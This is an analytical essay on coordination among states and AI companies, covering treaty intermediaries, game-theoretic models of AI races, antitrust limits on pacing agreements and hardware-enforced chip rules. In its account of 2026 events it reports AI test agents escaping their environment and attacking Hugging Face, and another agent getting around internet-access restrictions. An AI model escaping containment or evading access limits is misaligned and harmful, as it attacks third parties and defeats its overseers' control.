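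The Kyoto Protocol had much the same kinds of secretariat and scientific panel as the Montreal Protocol. But cutting fossil fuels was much more expensive than replacing CFCs, and Kyoto, unlike Montreal, had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out. These differences explain the protocols' different results better than anything their secretariats did.

### Whether states need officials to reach a deal

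In *A New Statecraft* (1999), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik challenged the common belief that international officials are often essential to negotiations. Governments have millions of employees and long experience of diplomacy, so he asked why they should need a handful of officials to supply them with ideas. He examined the European Community's five main treaty bargains, from the Treaty of Rome in the 1950s to the Maastricht Treaty in the 1990s. He found that officials made a distinctive difference in only one, the Single European Act of the 1980s, which opened up trade within Europe.

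That case was unusual because the obstacles lay inside the member countries. The companies that would gain from a single market had not organised themselves, and each ministry dealt with only one part of the subject, such as customs checks or food standards. Officials in Brussels could combine the parts into one plan and rally the companies behind it. Once national leaders became interested, they made the main bargains themselves. In the other four cases, Moravcsik found the officials' efforts generally late, redundant or futile.

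He also criticised how other researchers chose their evidence. They tended to pick successful talks in which an official had been very active and conclude that the official was responsible for the success. To show this, they would have to rule out that a government would have done the same work if the official had not.

The political scientist Oran Young argued that bargaining among states often breaks down and that a skilled go-between can help. Moravcsik replied in *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation* (1999) that governments with reason to hide something from each other have a similar reason to hide it from a mediator. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model overcomes this problem only by being willing to let the talks fail, which would be hard for an official whose job is to secure a treaty.

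Kyoto is good evidence for Moravcsik's view. The negotiators had plenty of help, but the US Senate had already rejected the terms. He attributes failures on climate to governments' lack of a strong consensus for accepting short-term costs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also fits his view, since the two superpowers wrote its main provisions. INPO partly fits, because the utilities agreed among themselves, although an accident and a presidential panel had prompted them to act.

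The intermediary's role in the Montreal Protocol is harder to judge. Admirers give much of the credit to Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme and worked hard for a deal. Moravcsik calls such claims misleading unless they account for what the governments wanted, and the American estimates suggest that the United States wanted an agreement very much.

He acknowledges that his argument has limits. The European Community was a stable group of about a dozen similar democracies that had negotiated with each other for decades, and talks among nearly two hundred very different states may need more help. He also leaves out enforcement, where he thinks the incentives may be worse, because governments often have to reveal what they want in order to get a deal but can gain by hiding violations. In the four cases, intermediaries did most of their useful work after the parties had made a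 deal. The IAEA and INPO inspect, and the Multilateral Fund pays for compliance. States may therefore be able to do without mediators but still need inspectors.

### Capture, funding and consensus

A body that oversees an industry can end up serving it instead, which is known as capture. INPO is an obvious candidate because the companies it inspects fund and oversee it. According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged it during its first five years, but a review by senior executives then gave it more authority. That outcome makes sense because, although each company would like lenient inspections for itself, it wants strict ones for the others, whose accidents could close its own plants.

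INPO's confidentiality may encourage plant staff to speak more frankly, but it also makes capture hard to detect, because outsiders cannot tell whether the inspectors have been tough. The insurers and the official regulator provide some check.

The Montreal panels face a similar tradeoff. Experts from industry know which substitutes work, but their employers may profit from the answer.

Funders can also weaken an intermediary, without corrupting anyone, by giving it too little money. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. That is little more than half the lower estimate, and 28% less than the record $965 million for the previous three years reported in KT Press'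 *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat called the support adequate, but the same parties pay for the Secretariat. Donors can still decide how much money the Fund gets, although they can't dictate how it is spent because recipients hold half the seats on the committee that runs it.

When everyone has to agree, the result may be whatever the least willing party will accept. At the same meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed why the atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports can explain. They asked for more research and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

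The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without agreement, even though negotiators had removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", expressions of concern about North Korea's weapons and a direct call for new American and Russian arms talks, according to Geo News. The United States wanted the text to single out Iran, while Iran wanted it to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, as NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute* reports. It was the third review in a row to fail, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional dispute caused the deadlock each time.

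The treaty remains in force without a joint statement, and inspections do not depend on one. Voting can also keep a single state from blocking a decision. Two-thirds of the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, as long as majorities of both richer and poorer countries agree, and the decision binds the rest. In practice the parties have relied on consensus. The Ozone Secretariat warned in a July 2026 draft report that a dispute over one committee seat might force the first vote in the protocol's 40-year history.

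In 2006 the IAEA's governing board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

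## Agreements among AI companies

Only a few companies build frontier models, whereas the argument for intermediaries assumes many parties. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI bring the number to four, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026. Even six companies would need only 15 negotiations to settle terms in pairs. In the American oil industry, four or five companies could agree on how to share a field.

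The public takes no part in talks among companies, so a deal could be easy to reach but too weak.

### Whether a few leaders could simply agree

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked what stops the leaders of these companies from agreeing to pause. She names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all of whom say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity. If these four decided together to pause, Grace thinks they are probably rich, powerful and clever enough to win over the other people they needed and work out how to check on each other. She notes that one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. They would also need to win over the leader of China, but she thinks he is probably open to reason and wants something they could offer.

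At least two of the four have said they would like such a deal. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

One reply to Grace is that four companies cannot bind a fifth. If the leaders stop and a follower 12 months behind continues at the leaders' former speed, it catches up after 12 months. If the leaders slow to half speed, it catches up after 24 months, when they are 12 months behind where they would have been at full speed. Either way, the leaders can delay AI development by only about the length of their lead.

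Whether a deal among American companies would allow enough time depends on how long safety research takes. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right, the deal would not allow enough time even if every company kept to it.

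Investors might also object if a company paused alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market of $30 trillion. Shareholders who paid for rapid growth could try to replace a chief executive who gave it up. But they might welcome a pause that every rival joined, since all the companies could then spend less on computing power.

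Having few parties makes talks cheap, but it does not remove the temptation to cheat. The prisoner's dilemma needs only two developers.

### How competition pushes companies to take risks

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave later researchers a basic model of an AI race. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winning team's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the probability that everyone avoids a disaster.

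In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Each team then chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), capped at 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, μ is how much their capabilities can vary compared with the speed a team could gain by skipping all precautions, and *e* is the share of the prize's value that a team loses if a rival wins safely. If μ is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams take every precaution, while four teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face an even chance of disaster. In the paper's model, teams may also take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

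One way to make such a race less intense is to narrow the gap between winning and losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends a simple race model to companies that pledge in advance to share any enormous profits from AI. Such a pledge can benefit both the companies and society even when the race is well under way. When everyone's capabilities are public, companies would often accept a wider range of late pledges than early ones, so the case for signing early, before anyone knows who will win, does not always hold.

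*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of companies affects the race to AGI. In the model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first. Safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every company whoever causes it. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

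A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the first company to build AGI gains 100 if no catastrophe follows, and every company loses 300 if one does. The companies have equal resources, and each company's chance of being first equals its share of total spending on speed. The chance of catastrophe is 10% plus an amount *z* that is proportional to the winner's spending on speed.

1. If a company chooses *z* and each of its *n* − 1 rivals chooses *y*, it comes first with probability *z*/(*z* + (*n* − 1)*y*).
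2. A higher *z* makes it more likely to win but makes its victory more dangerous.
3. When every company makes its best choice given what the others do, each chooses *z* = 0.9(*n* − 1)/(5*n* − 1).

With two companies, *z* is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Coming first is then worth 100 × 0.8 − 300 × 0.2 = 20 on average.

| Companies | Chance of catastrophe | Value of coming first | Value of a rival coming first |
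|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −60 |
| 3 | 22.9% | 8.6 | −68.6 |
| 5 | 25% | 0 | −75 |
| 10 | 26.5% | −6.1 | −79.6 |

With more than five companies, the prize has a negative value, but they all keep racing. In a race of ten, each company expects to lose about 72. If one dropped out, it would expect to lose about 79, even though the other nine would slow down slightly, because it could no longer win but would still suffer any catastrophe. The companies would lose nothing if none of them raced.

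Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size of this kind in their model. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that companies suffer a catastrophe whether or not they are in the race, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. It also weakens the hope that fear of dying will restrain them, because in this range each company already counts its own losses in full. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model and calls the dangerous range the "suicide region".

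The same theory suggests several policies, though none works in every case. Having fewer, larger companies lowers the risk. In the example, merging five companies into two would cut the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 20%, but the two survivors would have a great deal of power over everyone else. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes catastrophe less likely if the market is below the critical size, because companies can put more into safety as well as speed, but more likely if the market is above that size. A government that limits computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one. A cautious public project might also help by making private companies less hasty.

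These results depend on companies having similar views of the danger. An executive who thinks doom is very unlikely will consider the prize valuable however many rivals there are.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can also slow companies down, because a company may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experiments. But the advantage of being first can make companies deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar.

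### When one company slows down first

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider commitment devices, which are ways for a company to bind itself to a slower and safer course. If rivals believe the commitment, they should slow down too. In the example with two companies, A and B, each adds 10 percentage points to the risk. The next table shows what happens if A binds itself to add only 5.

| Points of risk that A and B add if they win | Chance of catastrophe | A expects | B expects |
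|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10, with no commitment | 20% | −20 | −20 |
| 5 and 7.5, when only A commits | 16.5% | −15.5 | 0 |
| 5 and 5, when both commit | 15% | −2.5 | −2.5 |

A gains by committing even though it will probably lose the race, because B no longer has to run so fast and a catastrophe is less likely. But B gains much more, so each company would rather the other went first. A also has a reason to cheat. If B has already slowed to 7.5, A could secretly speed back up to about 9 and raise its expected payoff from −15.5 to −10.8.

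Moving from one commitment to two would make A 13 better off and B 2.5 worse off. A could therefore pay B to join, as in Coase's original argument. Alternatively, A could refuse to commit unless B did too. B would then choose between −2.5 and −20, so it would commit without being paid. A company that announces unconditional restraint gives up this leverage.

Fudenberg and Koh examine how quickly rivals need to notice that a company has slowed down. In their model, each of two companies keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop for good. Continuing raises a company's profits but risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. This risk disappears only when both have stopped.

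A company wants to continue developing AI roughly as long as another year's progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the yearly chance of disaster. If progress would add 20% to profits, the company carries on at a yearly risk of 10% but would rather stop at 25%, provided its rival stops too. If each can see immediately what the other does, the first to stop knows that the other will follow, so the race ends without a contract. It may still end much later than the public would like, because the companies count only their own profits.

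If each company learns only after a delay that the other has stopped racing, each prefers to wait for the other to stop first. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. If it is short, the companies stop in every equilibrium, but they overshoot the safe stopping point by a margin of about the same order as the delay.

The outcome also depends on how much the companies trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. With little trust, the race always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may either stop at once or race until disaster, and with a lot of trust, two rational companies will almost certainly stop. Faster detection does not always help, because it also means a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

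In this model, a company that stops cannot start again. A real company can end a pause whenever it likes, so its rivals learn much less from seeing it pause.

### Antitrust law

AI companies that agree to slow development may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts could treat a slowdown agreement as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm also warns of other legal risks, including breaches of directors' duties to shareholders.

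The danger depends on what the companies do together:

| Action | Likely position under American antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company pauses on its own | No agreement, so no collusion |
| Several lobby for a law that would slow them all | Generally protected, because they are petitioning the government |
| Several share safety research or agree on tests | Courts usually weigh the benefits against any harm to competition |
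| Several agree to limit training or delay releases | The greatest risk, because this may count as cutting output |

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that competing on speed makes AI unsafe.

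The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research projects more lenient treatment under antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the Act's protection only partial, which makes sense because Congress wrote it for companies that want to do research together rather than agree to limit their research. The firm recommends involving the government and perhaps asking for a new safe harbour, a legal exemption for conduct that meets set conditions.

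According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on their pace. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of his proposal within hours. But an American waiver would not protect the companies from competition authorities elsewhere, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that they have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver.

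Some critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would benefit established companies such as Anthropic and crush new ones that cannot afford to comply. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting the industry police itself.

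Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may ask for rules even without hoping to shut out newcomers, because a common limit relieves each of them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Both motives can be present at once, and a limit that raises profits may also reduce the risk. It would be more useful to ask what an exemption allows than why companies want it. An exemption that covered only training limits, banned any talk of prices or customers and required an official to be present would be much harder to abuse than a general waiver. The United States did something similar in 2020, when the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under official supervision during the pandemic.

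Some politicians have asked AI companies to reach an agreement without offering them protection from antitrust law. On 3 September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on every frontier developer to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and outsiders could verify. The five state legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, cannot waive federal antitrust law.

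### What the companies did in 2026

The government caused the first big delays of the year. According to Fortune (2026), export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a model.

In late July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* named Amodei and two other Anthropic founders among the signers. The number of signers later rose to 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter did not call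 for a stop or a pause. The letter committed none of the companies to anything. Appealing to the government also avoided the antitrust problem.

The letter followed an accident that month, in which about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. It explained in *Path to Astra* that it had also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused more training after another agent got around restrictions on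 its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's, and each was mainly repairing its own safeguards after its own accidents. The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop some work for a few weeks without a deal. This counts against the view, reported in July by Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that no company could risk slowing down alone. But the pauses are poor evidence that one would stop for a year.

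Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, but the other two were only proposals.

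Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. This was closer to an exchange, because one company matched another's public promise within hours, but neither had made its promise conditional. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything.

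Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back capabilities would help against criminals who misuse released models, but it would not have prevented the attack in July, because about 95% of the agents were running an internal model that OpenAI had not released.

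President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord looks the most like a bargain because rivals accepted the same terms in one document. In substance, though, it was a joint statement of steps that each company could take alone. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of the three promises limits how fast a company may develop AI.

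On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and listed further steps the company had taken on its own. He relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread without any agreement. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it.

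This mechanism seems plausible for practices that attract staff and cost little. Slowing down is much more expensive. Amodei admits that being in the lead, which gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, also speeds up the field. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws others into both races, and that the standards at its "top" are still far too low.

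Amodei's second essay also outlines a law that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. In his first, he had called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to set a pace, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. Under such a law, the companies would not need to trust each other or ask for an antitrust waiver, but the law would not bind their competitors in China.

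## Agreements among states on AI risk

The American and Chinese governments would have to agree on limits themselves to restrain companies in both countries. With only two main parties, they would avoid most of the difficulties of large groups. But either might still gain by breaking the deal, depending mainly on how much the winner of a race would get and how likely a race is to end in catastrophe.

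### How the numbers change the game

Suppose two equally advanced states can agree to develop AI slowly and share the results. Each then gets a payoff of 45 unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 2% chance of happening and would leave both with nothing. The agreement is therefore worth about 44 to each. In a race, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. A state that races while the other keeps to the agreement has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance.

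Let *r* be the chance that a race causes a catastrophe, and assume for now that it is the same with one racer or two. Racing alone is then worth 80 × (1 − *r*), which is more than 44 if *r* is below about 45%.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Both keep the agreement | Race alone | Keep it while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 76 | 19 | 47.5 |
| 30% | 44 | 56 | 14 | 35 |
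| 60% | 44 | 32 | 8 | 20 |

If the risk is 5%, both states would rather race than sign. The same holds up to about 12%, so no agreement on these terms is possible in that range. At 30%, both states prefer the agreement to a race, but they face a prisoner's dilemma.

At 60%, a state does best to show restraint if the other does, because racing alone brings only 32. If the other races, it does best to race too, since that brings 20 instead of 8. So each state will keep the agreement if it trusts the other to keep it. Two analysts who disagree about whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust may therefore disagree only about *r*.

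In these figures, a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race. If each state counts it as a loss of 100, a state does better by racing alone only when *r* is below 21%. With a loss of 1,000, the limit is about 5%. The limit never falls below 2%, however bad the catastrophe, because the agreement itself carries a 2% risk. A government convinced that its own scientists could keep the risk of racing below 2% would still race.

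### The case that racing does not pay

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the view that a state such as the United States should hurry to build AGI before its rivals. They find four assumptions behind it:

1. AGI is possible soon.
2. Whoever controls it alone gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world.
3. A nation's security depends heavily on who gets that advantage.
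4. Other states are racing or soon will be.

Supporters of racing add that the benefits of AGI would come sooner, that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that AI that can improve AI could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. On this view, the states face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races.

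Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept all four assumptions but argue that racing is still a mistake because it brings several dangers. AI could escape human control, or the winner could misuse it. Rivals might start a war to stop the leader. Rapid change might break down one social system after another, or people might gradually hand over so much control to AI that they could not take it back. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the others. With five independent risks of 5% each, for example, the chance that at least one occurs is 23%.

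They then question the second and fourth assumptions. The first state to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others, which could catch up. Racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, and cooperation or deterrence can change what the opponent does. Because their argument concerns the order of the payoffs rather than their size, a reader who puts the combined risk from all five dangers at 3% could accept most of the reasoning and still favour a race.

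In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that make the race attractive also make it self-defeating, because a rival that expects the winner to dominate it has a strong reason to attack first. Suppose a state that races alone faces a 40% chance of an attack that leaves both sides with nothing. Racing is then worthwhile only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 8%, compared with 45% if there were no risk of attack. They conclude that the states face a problem of trust. The argument depends on the rival noticing the race in time and being able to stop it, so it applies less well to a secret project.

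*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models how severe a catastrophe must be for restraint to be a state's better choice. Two states each decide once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. A state that pauses takes every precaution. It moves more slowly but can still win, and if it does, there is no risk of catastrophe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

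With two equally capable states and a winner that takes everything, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, which counts as 1.
2. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, assuming that both know fairly well what it takes to build superintelligence.
3. It wins safely 69.5% of the time and causes a catastrophe 12.3% of the time.
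4. It has therefore gained 0.195 in safe wins but faces an expected loss of 0.123*C*, where *C* is the cost of a catastrophe compared with the value of a safe win.
5. Racing pays only if *C* is below about 1.6.

A catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as victory is good would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. That threshold is low if the catastrophe is human extinction. But until *C* reaches 8.9, a state's best response to a racing rival is still to race, so the states also need to trust each other. The next table applies the model's formulas to equally capable states under other conditions.

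| Conditions | Both race | Restraint needs trust | Both pause whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, but the route to superintelligence is less certain | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

States can more easily exercise restraint when racing is less likely to bring victory or when losing would harm them less. Sharing the benefits of AI would reduce the harm of losing, so it would encourage restraint even if it did nothing directly for safety.

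Now suppose the race is unequal, and one state has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice. That state will pause whatever its rival does once *C* is above about 1. The weaker state has a 10% chance of winning if it pauses too and a 33% chance if it races, so it keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.7. The paper calls this situation "Subversion". The usual worry is that the leader will not give up its lead, but here the state that is behind may be much harder to persuade.

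*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that governments increasingly see *C* as high. It cites a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence is rather weak, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and polls of the public do not measure what leaders believe. The paper also acknowledges that each government contains people playing their own games, such as a ruling party that has to win the next election.

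### Why fear may not stop a race

David Tan, whose "suicide region" model also appears in the discussion of companies, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about states. In that model, two rivals can each deploy AGI at any time, and whoever goes first takes most of the prize. A catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it, so the potential loss doesn't affect either rival's choice between going first and coming second. Both therefore race, even when each expects to end up worse off.

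The same thing happens in the game above. Let a catastrophe cost each state *D* on top of losing the prize, and suppose the rival is already racing:

- Joining the race is worth 50 × (1 − *r*) − *rD*.
- Keeping to the agreement is worth 20 × (1 − *r*) − *rD*.

The difference is 30 × (1 − *r*), whatever the size of *D*. Even a state that fears extinction joins in, because staying out would not reduce the danger.

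The *D* terms no longer cancel if a second racer adds to the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with one racer and 15% with two, joining the race is worth 42.5 − 0.15*D* and staying out is worth 18 − 0.1*D*, so the state stays out if *D* is above 490. Tan's result therefore depends on a state having almost no influence over the risk once its rival has started. But in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses still has some chance of winning and so of preventing the catastrophe.

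Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because they would not reduce the prize for winning it. The events of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, governments talked more about AI risk and companies paused some of their work, but the race continued.

The threat of retaliation kept the two developers honest in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, but retaliation is no use against a rival that has already won. Suppose a developer that cheats in that game has a probability *w* of winning outright during the first year and then earning 100 a year forever. If it does not win, it earns 40 a year once its rival retaliates. From the second year on, cheating therefore earns an average of 40 + 60*w* a year, compared with 60 for keeping the agreement. If *w* is above one-third, cheating earns more on average in every year, so even an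 endlessly patient developer would cheat.

The table compares what each of these arguments takes for granted.

| Argument | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Each state decides once, and one that pauses can still win safely | A pause can serve each state's interest if catastrophe is costly enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Racing brings several separate dangers, and victory may not bring domination | Racing is in no state's interest |
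| Katzke and Futerman | A race gives the rival a reason to attack | The problem is one of trust |
| Tan | Both sides suffer any catastrophe equally, and the first takes most of the prize | States race although they expect to lose by it |
| Final winner | Cheating may end the game before anyone can respond | Threats of later retaliation do not work |

The optimists mainly explain why two states that are both holding back might continue to do so. Tan and the argument about a final winner explain why it is hard to get both states to hold back, or to keep them doing so once one secretly stops. Both could be right, since an agreement that would be stable once in force may never start because neither state will hold back first.

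### When more information raises the risk

An agreement that requires states to share how far they have got may not always make a race safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, 2024) examines this question. It is one of several studies that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites for the point that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are almost level. Learning that a race is close can therefore be dangerous.

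The effect of other news depends on how much the states fear a catastrophe. In the winner-takes-all case with *C* at 1.2, two states that believe they are level both race, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If they learn that one of them has a 90% chance of winning, that state pauses while the weaker one keeps racing, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5%.

With *C* at 2, the same news raises the risk from zero to 5%. Without it, two level states that trust each other both pause. When they learn of the lead, the weaker state races.

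A pause can be easiest to reach when neither state knows which of them is ahead. If they know only that one of them is far ahead, each fears throwing away a winning position, and with *C* at 2, both pause even without trust. This supports Forethought's case for early agreements, since the ignorance will not last. It also suggests that inspectors should report whether a state is keeping its promises and reveal as little as possible about how advanced its AI is.

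### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leading state could share some of its AI technology with a weaker one that agrees to stop racing and give up its own dangerous programme. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager proposed this exchange, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, in *The IAEA Solution* (2022).

Suppose the leader would win a race 80% of the time and the laggard 20%, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. For a prize of 100, the race is worth 56 to the leader and 14 to the laggard. If the laggard stops, the leader can proceed carefully with a 2% chance of catastrophe, so the prize is worth 98. The two then have 28 more to share than if they had raced.

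The laggard needs at least 14 of the 98, or about 14%, and the leader can give away up to 42, or about 43%. If they settle on 25%, the laggard gets 24.5 and the leader 73.5. This is a Coasean bargain with a side payment in kind.

However, the laggard could take the technology and start racing again. If what it has learned raises its chance of winning from 20% to 40%, breaking the deal is worth 28 to it, so a quarter share is no longer enough. The leader would have to offer at least 29%, which it would still be willing to do. If the laggard's chance rises above 60%, it would need more than the leader is willing to give, and no deal is possible.

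The leader should therefore share what is valuable to the laggard but of little use in a race. For example, offering free use of an AI system that designs medicines would be better than sharing the method for training it. AI has so many uses that it is hard to tell what would help a rival in a race. A supplier can misjudge this, as Canada did when it supplied a reactor whose plutonium India later used in a nuclear test.

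The laggard could also be cheated. After stopping for two years, it would be further behind and its threat to race would be weaker, so the leader could stop sharing. Handing over the technology in stages would limit how much either side could lose at once. But this would not help at the end, when the leader has the finished system and needs nothing more from the laggard.

### Rules built into the chips

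The other bargain relies on hardware to make cheating unattractive. Onni Aarne and James Petrie (2025) consider international uses of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would fit AI chips with a secure component that can prove how the chips are being used or block work that breaks agreed rules. States could use the component only to check on each other, or agree on rules that the chips would enforce. They use game theory to argue that an agreement covering all important AI chips could be stable under reasonable assumptions about what states want and how likely a catastrophe is.

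The first game in this section shows what stability requires. The agreement is worth 44 to each state. A state that breaks it gets 80 × (1 − *r*) if nobody notices in time. If somebody does notice and there are no special chips, the other state can only start racing too, which leaves the cheat with 50 × (1 − *r*). With special chips, the cheat might lose the use of most of its chips, leaving it with a 20% chance of winning, worth 20 × (1 − *r*).

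| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Detection rate needed if the other state can only race too | Detection rate needed if the cheat also loses its chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No rate is high enough | 52% |
| 20% | 83% | 41% |
| 30% | 57% | 28% |

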